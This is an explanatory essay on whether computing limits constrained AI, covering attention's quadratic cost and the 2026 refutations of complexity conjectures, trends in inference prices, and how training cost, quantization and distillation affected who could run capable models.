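The number of steps also depends on the length of the vectors. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that takes about n^(2−1/d) steps for vectors of any fixed length d, even when the scores are large. Huang and Chen have since reduced this to nearly n for lengths 2 and 3, n^(4/3) for 4 and 5, and n^(3/2) for 6 and 7. For GPT-3's length of 128, their exponent is 1.97. At a million tokens that would save about a third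 of the comparisons, but the factors the formula leaves out, which grow with d, would probably add far more work than that.

Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, studied a task instead of a formula. The task is to find the most similar pair in a collection of documents, at least approximately. They proved that a transformer can do this, and that under the same kind of assumption no method can do it for every collection in much less than quadratic time. Their result therefore applies to any faster replacement for attention.

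| Result | Assumption | Accuracy required | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duman Keles and colleagues | SETH | Exact, or a small error in each output | Worst case |
| Alman and Song | SETH | An error that shrinks as a power of n | Worst case, with entries of order √log n |
| Alman and Yu | SETH, by way of orthogonal vectors | The most similar pair, at least approximately | Worst-case collections of documents |
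| Huang and Chen | Orthogonal vectors | An error that shrinks as a power of n, or a fixed error if the values are scaled up | Worst case, with vectors whose length grows with n |

### Why engineers could ignore the theorems

A worst-case bound means only that every fast method fails or slows down on some input. The inputs in these proofs encode formulas and look nothing like a contract or a computer program. If a trained model puts nearly all its weight on a few hundred tokens, sparse attention can skip the rest and lose very little. Duman Keles and colleagues named the case of average inputs as an open question.

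The bounds also limit only the exponent. Zhou points out that they don't rule out an improvement from n² to n² divided by a power of log n. Dividing by the square of the binary logarithm would cut the work for a million tokens by a factor of about 400. A hybrid model that keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers is still quadratic, so it doesn't conflict with any of the theorems.

Developers can also change what the model computes. Sliding windows and linear attention don't produce the same output as ordinary attention, even approximately, so a lower bound on ordinary attention's running time doesn't apply to them. Duman Keles and colleagues also proved that attention takes only linear time if a polynomial replaces the exponential. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model trained that way performs well.

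Alman and Yu's theorem does apply to these substitutes, but the task it shows to be quadratic takes little compute. Suppose a law firm wants the most similar pair among 100,000 court filings, each summarised as a vector of 1,000 numbers. Comparing all five billion pairs takes about 10¹³ FLOP. The hardware that rented for under a dollar an hour in 2021 could do this in a tenth of a second at full speed. A model that couldn't find the pair in one reading could write a short program to find it.

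### What fell in October 2026

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a method for k-SAT that works for every fixed clause length. Its running time is roughly

2^(C · v · log log v / √log v)

where C is a constant. The fraction log log v / √log v shrinks towards zero as v grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cv for any fixed c. That refutes ETH, and SETH falls with it because SETH implies ETH.

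Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion independently. The notation in the title means the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens without human input. Both companies' methods count satisfying assignments as well as detecting them, and both companies have proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

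Neither result currently makes any practical computation faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's parameters, that OpenAI's method tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

The refutation removes the stated premise from the theorems that assume SETH. It doesn't show that their conclusions are false, as Fortnow stresses in Computational Complexity, and it provides no fast method for attention. Fast attention would give a fast method for orthogonal vectors, which would give a fast method for satisfiability, but the recipes don't turn a fast method for satisfiability into one for either of the other problems. Chukhin reports that nobody knows how to get a faster method for orthogonal vectors from the new results.

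The proofs about attention also don't have to assume anything about satisfiability. Gupta and colleagues assumed SETH for their lower bounds, but their argument uses the orthogonal vectors problem as an intermediate step, so anyone who still accepts the orthogonal vectors conjecture can start from there instead. Huang and Chen derive a quadratic bound directly from that conjecture, for vectors whose length grows with n. The three-step reduction above also gives a quadratic bound for ordinary attention without using SETH.

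### Does the orthogonal vectors conjecture still stand?

As of November 2026, nobody has refuted the conjecture. The best known method for vectors of length c·log n takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, so its advantage over checking every pair shrinks as c grows. Researchers still build on the conjecture. *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026), for instance, assumes a version that also covers randomized methods, which Duman Keles and colleagues had left open.

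But the reasons for believing it have become weaker. SETH, which implied it, is false. The Hyperclique Hypothesis, a conjecture about finding tightly connected groups in networks, had also supported the hardness of orthogonal vectors for moderately long vectors. Fischer refuted it with a method that came almost entirely from AI. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had already disproved two more standard conjectures, one about finding three numbers that add up to zero and the other about shortest paths in networks.

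*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) contains notes that William Gasarch wrote two years before these results. He believed all the conjectures at the time, mainly because many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, but he added that this was "not mathematical evidence". The evidence for the orthogonal vectors conjecture is much the same today.

Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with a weaker conjecture, that 3-SAT takes more than 2^(vᶜ) steps for some c between 0 and 1. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) argues that a hypothesis Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990 remains plausible. But the old argument can't prove the quadratic bound from weaker conjectures about short clauses. Just writing out its two lists of half-assignments takes about 2^(v/2) steps, and any conjecture about fixed clause lengths that is compatible with the new methods must allow for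 a solution in that much time.

Zhou gets around this by using formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows. OpenAI's guarantee doesn't cover such formulas. If a recent hypothesis about a special family of them is true, the orthogonal vectors problem remains hard for vectors whose length is a power of log n, which is enough for many quadratic bounds. But researchers have had little time to try to disprove the hypothesis.

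Chukhin proved, without assuming any hypothesis, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need nearly n² gates to solve orthogonal vectors, again for vectors whose length is a power of log n. But such circuits are very limited and can't efficiently tell whether a long list contains an odd number of ones. The methods that disproved the other conjectures were algebraic and relied on adding and subtracting, which these circuits do badly, so Chukhin's theorem does little to rule out another disproof of that kind.

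Refuting the orthogonal vectors conjecture wouldn't by itself produce faster attention either, again because the recipes work in only one direction. Even if faster attention were found, the gain could be tiny. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent for the three-number problem from 2 to 1.9992. The same improvement in attention, with no added overhead, would save about 1% of the comparisons a model makes when reading a million tokens.

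## Was it too expensive to run a capable model?

The theorems about attention describe how computation grows with the length of a text, but not what a page of writing or an hour of work costs. The 2021 LessWrong post from the first section estimated that a page from a model much larger than GPT-3 would cost $60. In 2023, two forecasters estimated that human-level AI would cost at least $250,000 an hour to run. The price of a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of five to ten a year, which would make even the $250,000 hour affordable in five to seven years. But the newest models cost more to run each year, so a capability can still be too expensive for most uses when it first appears.

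### Sixty dollars for 750 words

*Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* questioned whether the first human-level model would transform the world almost at once. Some people expect it to because a company that has paid for the training could then run unlimited cheap copies. But OpenAI had reported in 2018 that most deep learning compute went to inference. The post estimated that a page from a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would cost $60, assuming that GPT-3's price of 6 cents per page would rise in proportion to the number of parameters. The factor of 1,000 was based on the similar increase in size from GPT-1 to GPT-3.

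The author expected better methods to lower the 6-cent cost and longer context windows to raise it. Letting the model revise its text would also raise it, since the 6 cents covered only a single pass without corrections. The author did not know which effects would be larger. The later note called inference cost only a possible bottleneck. It added that nobody knew how this cost would develop and that running many copies of an extremely large model might have to wait for new computers.

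The post was too pessimistic about memory. Its author wrote that GPT-3 needed hundreds of GPUs just to hold its parameters, and that supercomputers at the time might be unable to store a model 1,000 times larger. At 16 bits per parameter, five 80 GB chips can hold GPT-3, and 4,375 can hold the larger model. The author also wrote that the largest clusters already had tens of thousands of GPUs.

The post's doubt that enough computers existed to run 8 billion copies has held up better. A copy that handles 250 words a minute, about human reading speed, processes 5.6 tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that the world's supply at the end of 2025 was between 500 million tokens a second for long requests and 20 billion for short ones. That would be enough for 90 million to 3.6 billion copies of Kimi K2.6, which is not human-level. If supply keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, it will be enough for 8 billion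 copies during 2026 for short requests and in 2029 for long ones.

### Distillation and rented hardware

Gwern, a writer on AI, replied that the post ignored how far developers can shrink a finished model. Gwern thought the most reliable way to get a small, cheap model was to build a large, expensive one and then distil it. Customers were already working out a task with the largest version of GPT-3, then moving it to a version with under a billion parameters. Gwern also recalled that computer Go masters had cost more than human ones for only a few months in 2016.

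The author replied with results from the Switch Transformer, a Google model. Distilling it into a model five times smaller lost most of the performance gained from the larger size. Gwern answered that, in the same experiments, a model 99% smaller still kept a third of the gain. Both descriptions were accurate, but in 2021 nobody could tell from them how good small models would become.

They also disagreed about mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many parts and use only a few of them for each token. The author thought this design mainly made training cheaper, while Gwern thought it was mainly meant to make the finished model cheaper to run. Later models support Gwern's view. One of DeepSeek's models uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computation 18-fold, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026). The model still needs enough memory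 for all 671 billion.

Other readers looked at the price of hardware. One found that Amazon rented eight A100 chips for $11.57 an hour on a three-year contract, or about 430 trillion operations a second per dollar of hourly rent. Renting them on demand cost about ten times as much. Even at the first section's more cautious figure of 100 trillion operations a second per dollar of hourly rent, the $60 page would have needed only about $1 of computing at full speed. The author accepted that this price was probably more realistic and made a significant difference.

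The reader who had proposed the cautious figure expected a model capable of human-level work to transform the economy quickly, even if it took a million times GPT-3's compute. The reader thought a shortage of hardware would "fortunately" slow the change at first, but probably not for long.

### A quarter of a million dollars an hour

The higher estimate comes from an entry in an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043, and defined it as AI that can learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) splits the question into ten steps, estimates the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplies them to get 0.4%. The least likely step, at 16%, is that running such a system would cost less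 than $25 an hour.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their cost estimate on the human brain. An earlier estimate had put the brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second by counting one operation each time a signal crosses a connection between nerve cells. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied this by about 1,000, because researchers had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one nerve cell, and by another 100, because a cell also computes when it does not fire. The result was 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. An Nvidia H100 chip delivers about 10¹⁵ and might rent for $2.50 an hour at large scale, so one artificial worker would need 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

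The 16% takes into account that AI might need far less calculation than a brain, or far more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave each of ten possible requirements, from 10¹⁶ operations a second to 10²⁵, a probability of 10%. They then asked how much better chips would have to become:

| Operations per second for one worker | Improvement in chips needed to get below $25 an hour | Probability of that improvement |
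|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or fewer | 10 times | 98% |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 times | 48% |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 times | 8% |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,000 times | 2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | Over 10,000 times | Treated as zero |

A tenth of the sum of the last column is 15.6%. This figure is sensitive to rounding, because five combinations of chips and requirements come to exactly $25 an hour and count as failures. Counting them as successes would raise it from 16% to 26%. The overall forecast is less sensitive, because even if cheap operation were certain, the other nine steps would leave a probability of only 2.5%.

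Electricity looked like a harder limit than chips. At the top of the range, a single AI worker would use about $100,000 of electricity an hour, and 100 million workers would use about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore thought that if human-level AI became cheap by 2043, it would almost certainly be because it needed far less computation than a brain. They found this possibility the hardest to rule out, since a machine that answers telephones does not need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes. But early machines are often much less efficient than their natural counterparts, as with artificial muscles and artificial photosynthesis.

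Judging by existing models, much useful work seems to need very little computation by this standard. The DeepSeek model has 37 billion active parameters and performs about 74 billion operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, it performs 7.4 × 10¹² operations a second, less than a ten-millionth of the lower estimate for the brain. This comparison is inconclusive because the model cannot do everything a person can.

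In their essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that high costs would not prevent every catastrophe. They distinguished harms that require AI to do ordinary work on a huge scale from those that require a single exceptional act, such as designing a virus or nanobot that could wipe out humanity. Somebody needs to do that only once, so "cost is irrelevant". At their prices, a thousand hours of work would cost between $250 million and $2.5 billion, while Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could run one AI worker at the top of their range or 15 at the bottom.

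Their deadline is still 16 years away, so it is too early to judge the forecast. They projected that chips would deliver 27% more performance per dollar each year, or about 38 times as much in 15 years. Chips have so far improved faster than that. Epoch AI has measured gains of 49% a year since 2023, which would compound to about 400 times over 15 years.

### How fast have prices fallen?

The price of running a model depends on how good it has to be, so researchers choose a test score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this for six tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge, programming and conversation. Prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. GPT-4 launched in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at $0.12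 per million tokens.

These are prices per token, and they leave out reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer. A low price per token can hide a high price per answer if the model writes many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a whole test. They took the prices from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025, and estimated how fast cost fell at a constant score:

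| Test | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

Here, a best-value model is one that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. As the first section noted, better methods account for a factor of about 3 a year. Competition between companies also lowered prices without making the models cheaper to run, but there is a limit to how far profit margins can shrink.

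Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's: they count whole answers, include many more models, and leave out the early years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The last reason is doubtful, because Epoch AI found the steepest falls after January 2024, and its median rate of decline rose to 200 times a year when it dropped the older data. Including reasoning models probably explains more of the difference.

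Both studies found that the price of reaching a high score fell fastest. In Gundlach and colleagues' results, the cost of reaching the top range on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Simple work was already cheap, so there was less to save.

List prices show a different pattern, because each year's flagship is a much better model than the previous year's. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that the price of cheap models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. For models above $5 per million input tokens, the fitted curve explained only 3% of the variation. This is partly because Du grouped the models by price. A flagship whose price drops below $5 leaves the top group, so that group's price can't fall very far.

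Du also found that reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. The ratio varied widely, from 83 times as much in the third quarter of 2024 to half as much in early 2025, when DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for $0.55 per million tokens and OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du attributes the premium to market power, since no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. DeepSeek may not have been making a profit, but a 27-fold price gap between similar products is hard to explain by costs alone.

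The ARC-AGI tests, a set of abstract puzzles, show how quickly a new capability can become affordable. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview cost $27 per puzzle in its cheaper setting, while people charged roughly $5. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that by August 2025, on the same version of the test, GPT-5 solved 65.7% of the puzzles at $0.51 each and xAI's Grok 4 solved about 68% at around $1 each. Both scored somewhat lower than o3-preview, so part of the saving came from accepting a worse result.

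The last few percentage points cost by far the most. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* puts the cost of reaching 88% in late 2024 at roughly $4,500 per puzzle, about 170 times the cost of o3-preview's cheaper setting.

### Five orders of magnitude

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that the cost of human-level AI had to fall by at least five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. The margin formula from the first section gives the time this takes at different rates:

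| Rate of improvement | Factor per year | Time for a 100,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders projected | 1.27 | 48 years |
| Chips alone, as measured since 2023 | 1.49 | 29 years |
| List prices of cheap models (Du) | 1.88 | 18 years |
| Price of a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 | 7 to 5 years |
| Price of a fixed score, median (Epoch AI) | 50 | 3 years |

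Counting from 2023, a 48-year wait would end in 2071, and a wait of five to seven years would end between 2028 and 2030. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not forecast a 48-year wait. They expected chips to provide one or two orders of magnitude of improvement and thought the rest would most plausibly come from AI that needed less calculation. But they treated the amount of calculation needed as an unknown to guess once, while the price studies suggest that developers reduce it every year.

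The shorter wait depends on a large assumption, that the price of human-level work will fall as measured prices have. Measured prices start from a model that can already do the task. The $250,000 comes from a calculation about brains, and no one has ever sold human-level machine work at that price. If researchers first have to discover how to build such a machine, falling prices for today's abilities don't show when they will succeed. The formula also treats the starting cost as known, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spread it over nine orders of magnitude.

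### From test questions to jobs

The price of reaching a given test score may also fall faster than the price of doing real work. Developers sometimes train on test questions by accident, or choose training material with a test in mind. A small model can then match a larger one's score without being as useful. Epoch AI later called its price study less than ideal evidence for this reason, and because the study had left out reasoning models. It prefers a rough estimate that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

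Distillation has similar weaknesses. Heavily distilled models tend to fail more often when a task differs from their training examples, and they do disproportionately well on standard tests. Below some size, a model probably can't work independently on a wide range of tasks, however it is trained. If so, prices for that kind of work will fall more slowly once models approach that size.

The evidence is thinnest for the work that most resembles a job. For software repairs, Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points from best-value models, and the interval around their estimate includes no fall in price. They did not study agents that work for hours. Comparing prices at a constant test score also leaves out the cost of checking the work, since a company using a model with a 90% success rate still has to find the 10% of tasks that failed.

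### The same page in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for GPT-3 in 2021. On list prices alone, 750 words from the best model cost 5 cents, almost the same as the 6 cents they cost five years earlier. CloudZero, which sells software for managing computing costs, notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the same list prices as Astra.

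But GPT-6 Astra can reason before it writes, and customers pay the output rate for the reasoning tokens. The table shows what the page costs with different amounts of reasoning. The GPT-6 Sol price comes from OpenAI's rate table, and the GPT-6 Luna price comes from the computing vendor Yotta Labs (2026).

| Model | Price per million output tokens | No reasoning | 10,000 reasoning tokens | 100,000 reasoning tokens |
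|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2021) | $60 | 6 cents | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | 5 cents | 55 cents | $5.05 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | 1 cent | 11 cents | $1.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 0.05 cents | 0.6 cents | 5 cents |

Reading the 30,000-word report from the opening example would add 40 cents with GPT-6 Astra. The model can produce at most 128,000 tokens in one answer, so its deliberation costs at most $6.40 per answer. A customer would need 1.2 million output tokens to spend the $60 that the 2021 post predicted. Input costs a fifth less with GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

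The forecast failed mainly because developers improved their models without making them 1,000 times larger. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-6 Astra, but Kimi K2.6 has only about six times as many parameters as GPT-3. Better results did require more calculation per page, as the author predicted. Much of that extra calculation now comes from reasoning, which customers can reduce for easy tasks, unlike a model's size.

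### Why the newest models cost more

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the model with the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the test. This can happen even as the price of inference falls. If the price of a given amount of inference drops tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, running the new record-holder costs ten times more.

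About half of the measured progress among best-value models on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, but spending made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, improved those skills without directly raising the cost of use.

The range of 3 to 18 depends on very few models, since only five to seven set a record on each test. The costs were also small at first. Among best-value models, the median cost of a complete run of GPQA Diamond was 8 cents. Costs this low can grow quickly for some time before they approach an expert's fee, but a model that costs 1% of what a person charges would match that price in two years if its cost rose tenfold a year.

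### Does reasoning make the burden permanent?

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the most developed case that this burden will last. As Epoch AI summarises it, he argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which makes each answer cost more. He also argues that extra reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer reasoning. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more inference raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes roughly 100², or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning.

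To see whether agents were becoming uneconomic, Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, divided the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. He used a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour:

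| Model | Hourly cost at its most economical | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13, where its performance begins to level off |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 for 90-minute tasks |

Models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord compares such results to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical. He concludes that real applications will fall further and further behind METR's headline trend, though he calls the evidence moderate.

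Ord also found the high costs of OpenAI's models puzzling. METR had apparently estimated them from the price of o1, an older and expensive model, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. His method may inflate the estimates further. He divides a model's budget by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, but a budget large enough to raise that horizon has to cover the longest tasks that the model sometimes completes.

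Epoch AI accepts that people have to pay for longer reasoning each time they use it, but doubts that the price will stay high. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, o4-mini wrote 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. If prices fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $500 after two years.

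Epoch AI also considers the factor of 10,000 uncertain. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its chart, and the slopes depend on a handful of points. In other experiments at a much smaller scale, one method of reinforcement learning produced a line more than twice as steep as another. Better training methods could therefore produce much larger gains from the same compute.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a different objection. A model uses more tokens to build a whole program than to correct a single line, but a person would also need more time. He proposes dividing the model's cost by what a human would charge for the same task. If a new model completes tasks twice as long for twice the money, the ratio stays the same. Only a rising ratio shows that developers are buying progress with inference that they can't keep increasing. Greenblatt suspected that most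 progress in 2025 had not raised the ratio, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they are not evidence for this view.

The distinction weakens Ord's argument only if costs rise no faster than task length. It does not explain the rise in cost that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because their test questions stayed the same. The cost of a record score on those questions rose relative to a human's fee, though it often started at a few cents.

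Ord's most expensive example shows how long price might keep a new ability out of ordinary use. At $350 an hour, o3 costs $525 for a 90-minute task and succeeds half the time. If an employer can recognise failures at no cost and tries again after each one, a success costs $1,050 on average, compared with $180 for the engineer. If the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, this gap closes in 9 to 13 months. If each year's newest models start out three times as expensive relative to human labour as the previous year's, the delay grows by six to eight months every year.

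That delay applies to an employer who wants to save on wages. A government or criminal group that values secrecy, speed or a result that no available person can produce may pay $1,050 on the first day.

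## Did training cost and memory keep capable models in few hands?

Lower prices are less useful to someone planning a fraud than to an employer, because a company that sells access to a model can watch its customers and close their accounts. A private copy avoids this, but its owner has to train or download the model and have enough memory to run it. Public copies of GPT-2 took about six months to appear, and public models comparable to GPT-3 took about two years. Developers have since fitted similar abilities into much smaller models, which makes memory a weaker barrier, although the strongest models still need a data centre.

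### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The company published only a version less than a tenth of that size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but gave no estimate of the time or money they would need. It claimed only that withholding the model "limits the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this" and leaves more time for discussion.

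OpenAI had described its method and published some of the code, and the training text came from public web pages. The main thing an imitator lacked was compute. Shevlane, in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a history based on interviews with the people involved, puts the cost of renting it at $25,000 to $50,000. Other groups caught up while OpenAI was still releasing larger versions in stages:

| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | What others did |
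|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | – |
| May | 355 million | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI researchers announced Grover, a similar model for news articles, and held back its largest version |
| June | 355 million | A German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced a full-size copy |
| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University published a full-size copy |
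| September | 774 million | Salesforce published a model with 1.6 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion | – |

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy promised to publish his copy of GPT-2 on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of computing donated by Google. A researcher at MIRI persuaded him to hold it back, arguing that AI developers should be able to delay a release without others undermining the decision. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original.

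The Brown students succeeded with no previous experience of language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the compute for one training run at about $50,000. The students used $500,000 worth of free compute from Google on ten attempts, and the first was the best. One of them told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000 by letting the training run for more than a month. He thought Google had helped because it wanted researchers to publish work done on its chips.

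Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's staged release delayed a malicious user by about four to seven months. Cost explains only part of this delay. The start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 trained similar models but chose to follow OpenAI's schedule. Nvidia withheld an 8.3-billion-parameter model, according to an OpenAI employee, to avoid bad publicity.

Training a model as good as GPT-2 is now cheap enough for a hobby. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calculated that OpenAI trained the original on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at $8 an hour each, or $43,000 in all. In January 2026 he trained a model that matched GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, using eight H100s for three hours, for $73. By March, according to Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the price was $48, or about $15 on spare capacity that the provider can take back at any time. Most of the improvement since January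 came from switching to a better training dataset.

The cost fell from $43,000 to $73, a factor of 2.5 a year. If hardware improved by a factor of 1.49 a year throughout, better methods contributed a factor of about 1.7 a year, near the low end of the estimates in the first section. At the combined rate, someone with $1,000 would have had to wait about four years to train a model like GPT-2. A forecast like this, based on what an individual can afford, fails when a sponsor has a reason to help, and the students had their model in six months because Google paid.

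Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy head at the time, later compared predicting when such risks will arrive to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the date wrong (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

### Who could run a model like GPT-3?

GPT-3 increased both training costs and memory requirements. Lohn and Musser estimated that training it probably cost about $4.6 million, roughly a hundred times as much as GPT-2, and its parameters take up 350 GB at 16 bits each. Meta offered approved researchers a comparable model, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Two months later, an international research collaboration released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. The researcher Ben Cottier estimated that both models performed about two percentage points worse than GPT-3 on average.

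Cottier also estimated that 5,000 people could run BLOOM on hardware they owned or rented, with a 90% interval from 100 to 45,000. The cheapest suitable machine he found was a server with eight 80 GB chips, which rented for $10 an hour. BLOOM could generate 150 million words a day on it for $240, while OpenAI would have charged $4,000 for the same amount from GPT-3. On that server, generating 100,000 emails of 200 words each would have taken about three hours and cost $32.

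Skill limited the number of people who could run a capable model more than money did. Cottier assumed that an excellent computer science graduate with some training in language processing would need up to three months to get BLOOM running. One reader replied that this was far too pessimistic, having got a similar model with 120 billion parameters running in about five hours for $10. The estimate also left out people who could use BLOOM through someone else's server, which a free web page already let them do.

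Cottier had estimated that even a very large deployment of such a model would cost only about 20% as much as developing it, with a 90% interval from 10% to 68%. In February 2023 he also corrected this part of his analysis, writing that the most successful commercial models used much more total compute in deployment than in development. At Facebook, for example, inference took 70% of the power capacity for AI, training 20% and experiments 10%.

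He still thought development was the greater barrier. A developer has to pay for nearly the whole training run before getting a useful model, whereas a user can start with one server and add more later. The correction therefore matters most for companies with millions of customers, and hardly at all for someone who wants to generate 100,000 emails.

### Fitting a model into less memory

Quantization saves memory by rounding every parameter to one of a few values. Four bits can represent 16 values. If a group of parameters lies between −0.8 and 0.7, a program can space these values 0.1 apart and store 0.234 as 0.2, with a rounding error of at most 0.05. Eight bits can represent 256 values, which reduces the largest error to about 0.003. A single unusually large parameter widens the range and makes the rounding coarser for its whole group, so programs use small groups or store the largest parameters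 separately.

A good method rounds a model's parameters to 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. GPTQ, published in 2022, adjusts the parameters it has not yet rounded to compensate for the errors it has already made. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, it raised OPT-175B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 8.34 to 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits. At 3 bits the parameters take up 66 GB, so OPT-175B fits on one 80 GB chip instead of five.

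For a current example, take Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters that Willison ran on his laptop in November 2026. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter it takes up 54 GB. Halving the bits halves the memory:

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 352 GB | 176 GB | 88 GB |
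| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

The program also has to store the scale of each group. One 16-bit number for every 32 parameters adds half a bit per parameter, which brings Qwen's smallest version to about 15 GB. The key-value cache takes up more memory. A laptop with 32 GB could hold both, but one with 16 GB probably could not.

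Distillation instead reduces the number of parameters, by training a small model to match a large model's probabilities for the next word. After "The cat sat on the", for example, the large model might give "mat" a probability of 60%, "rug" 20% and "chair" 10%. These probabilities provide more information than ordinary text, which shows only the one word that came next. An outsider who can only buy the large model's answers can train on those, but they contain just the words it produced, without the probabilities.

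The loss of accuracy depends on how far the developer shrinks the model. It was slight for DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller than BERT, and severe for the version of the Switch Transformer that Gwern cited, which is 99% smaller than the original.

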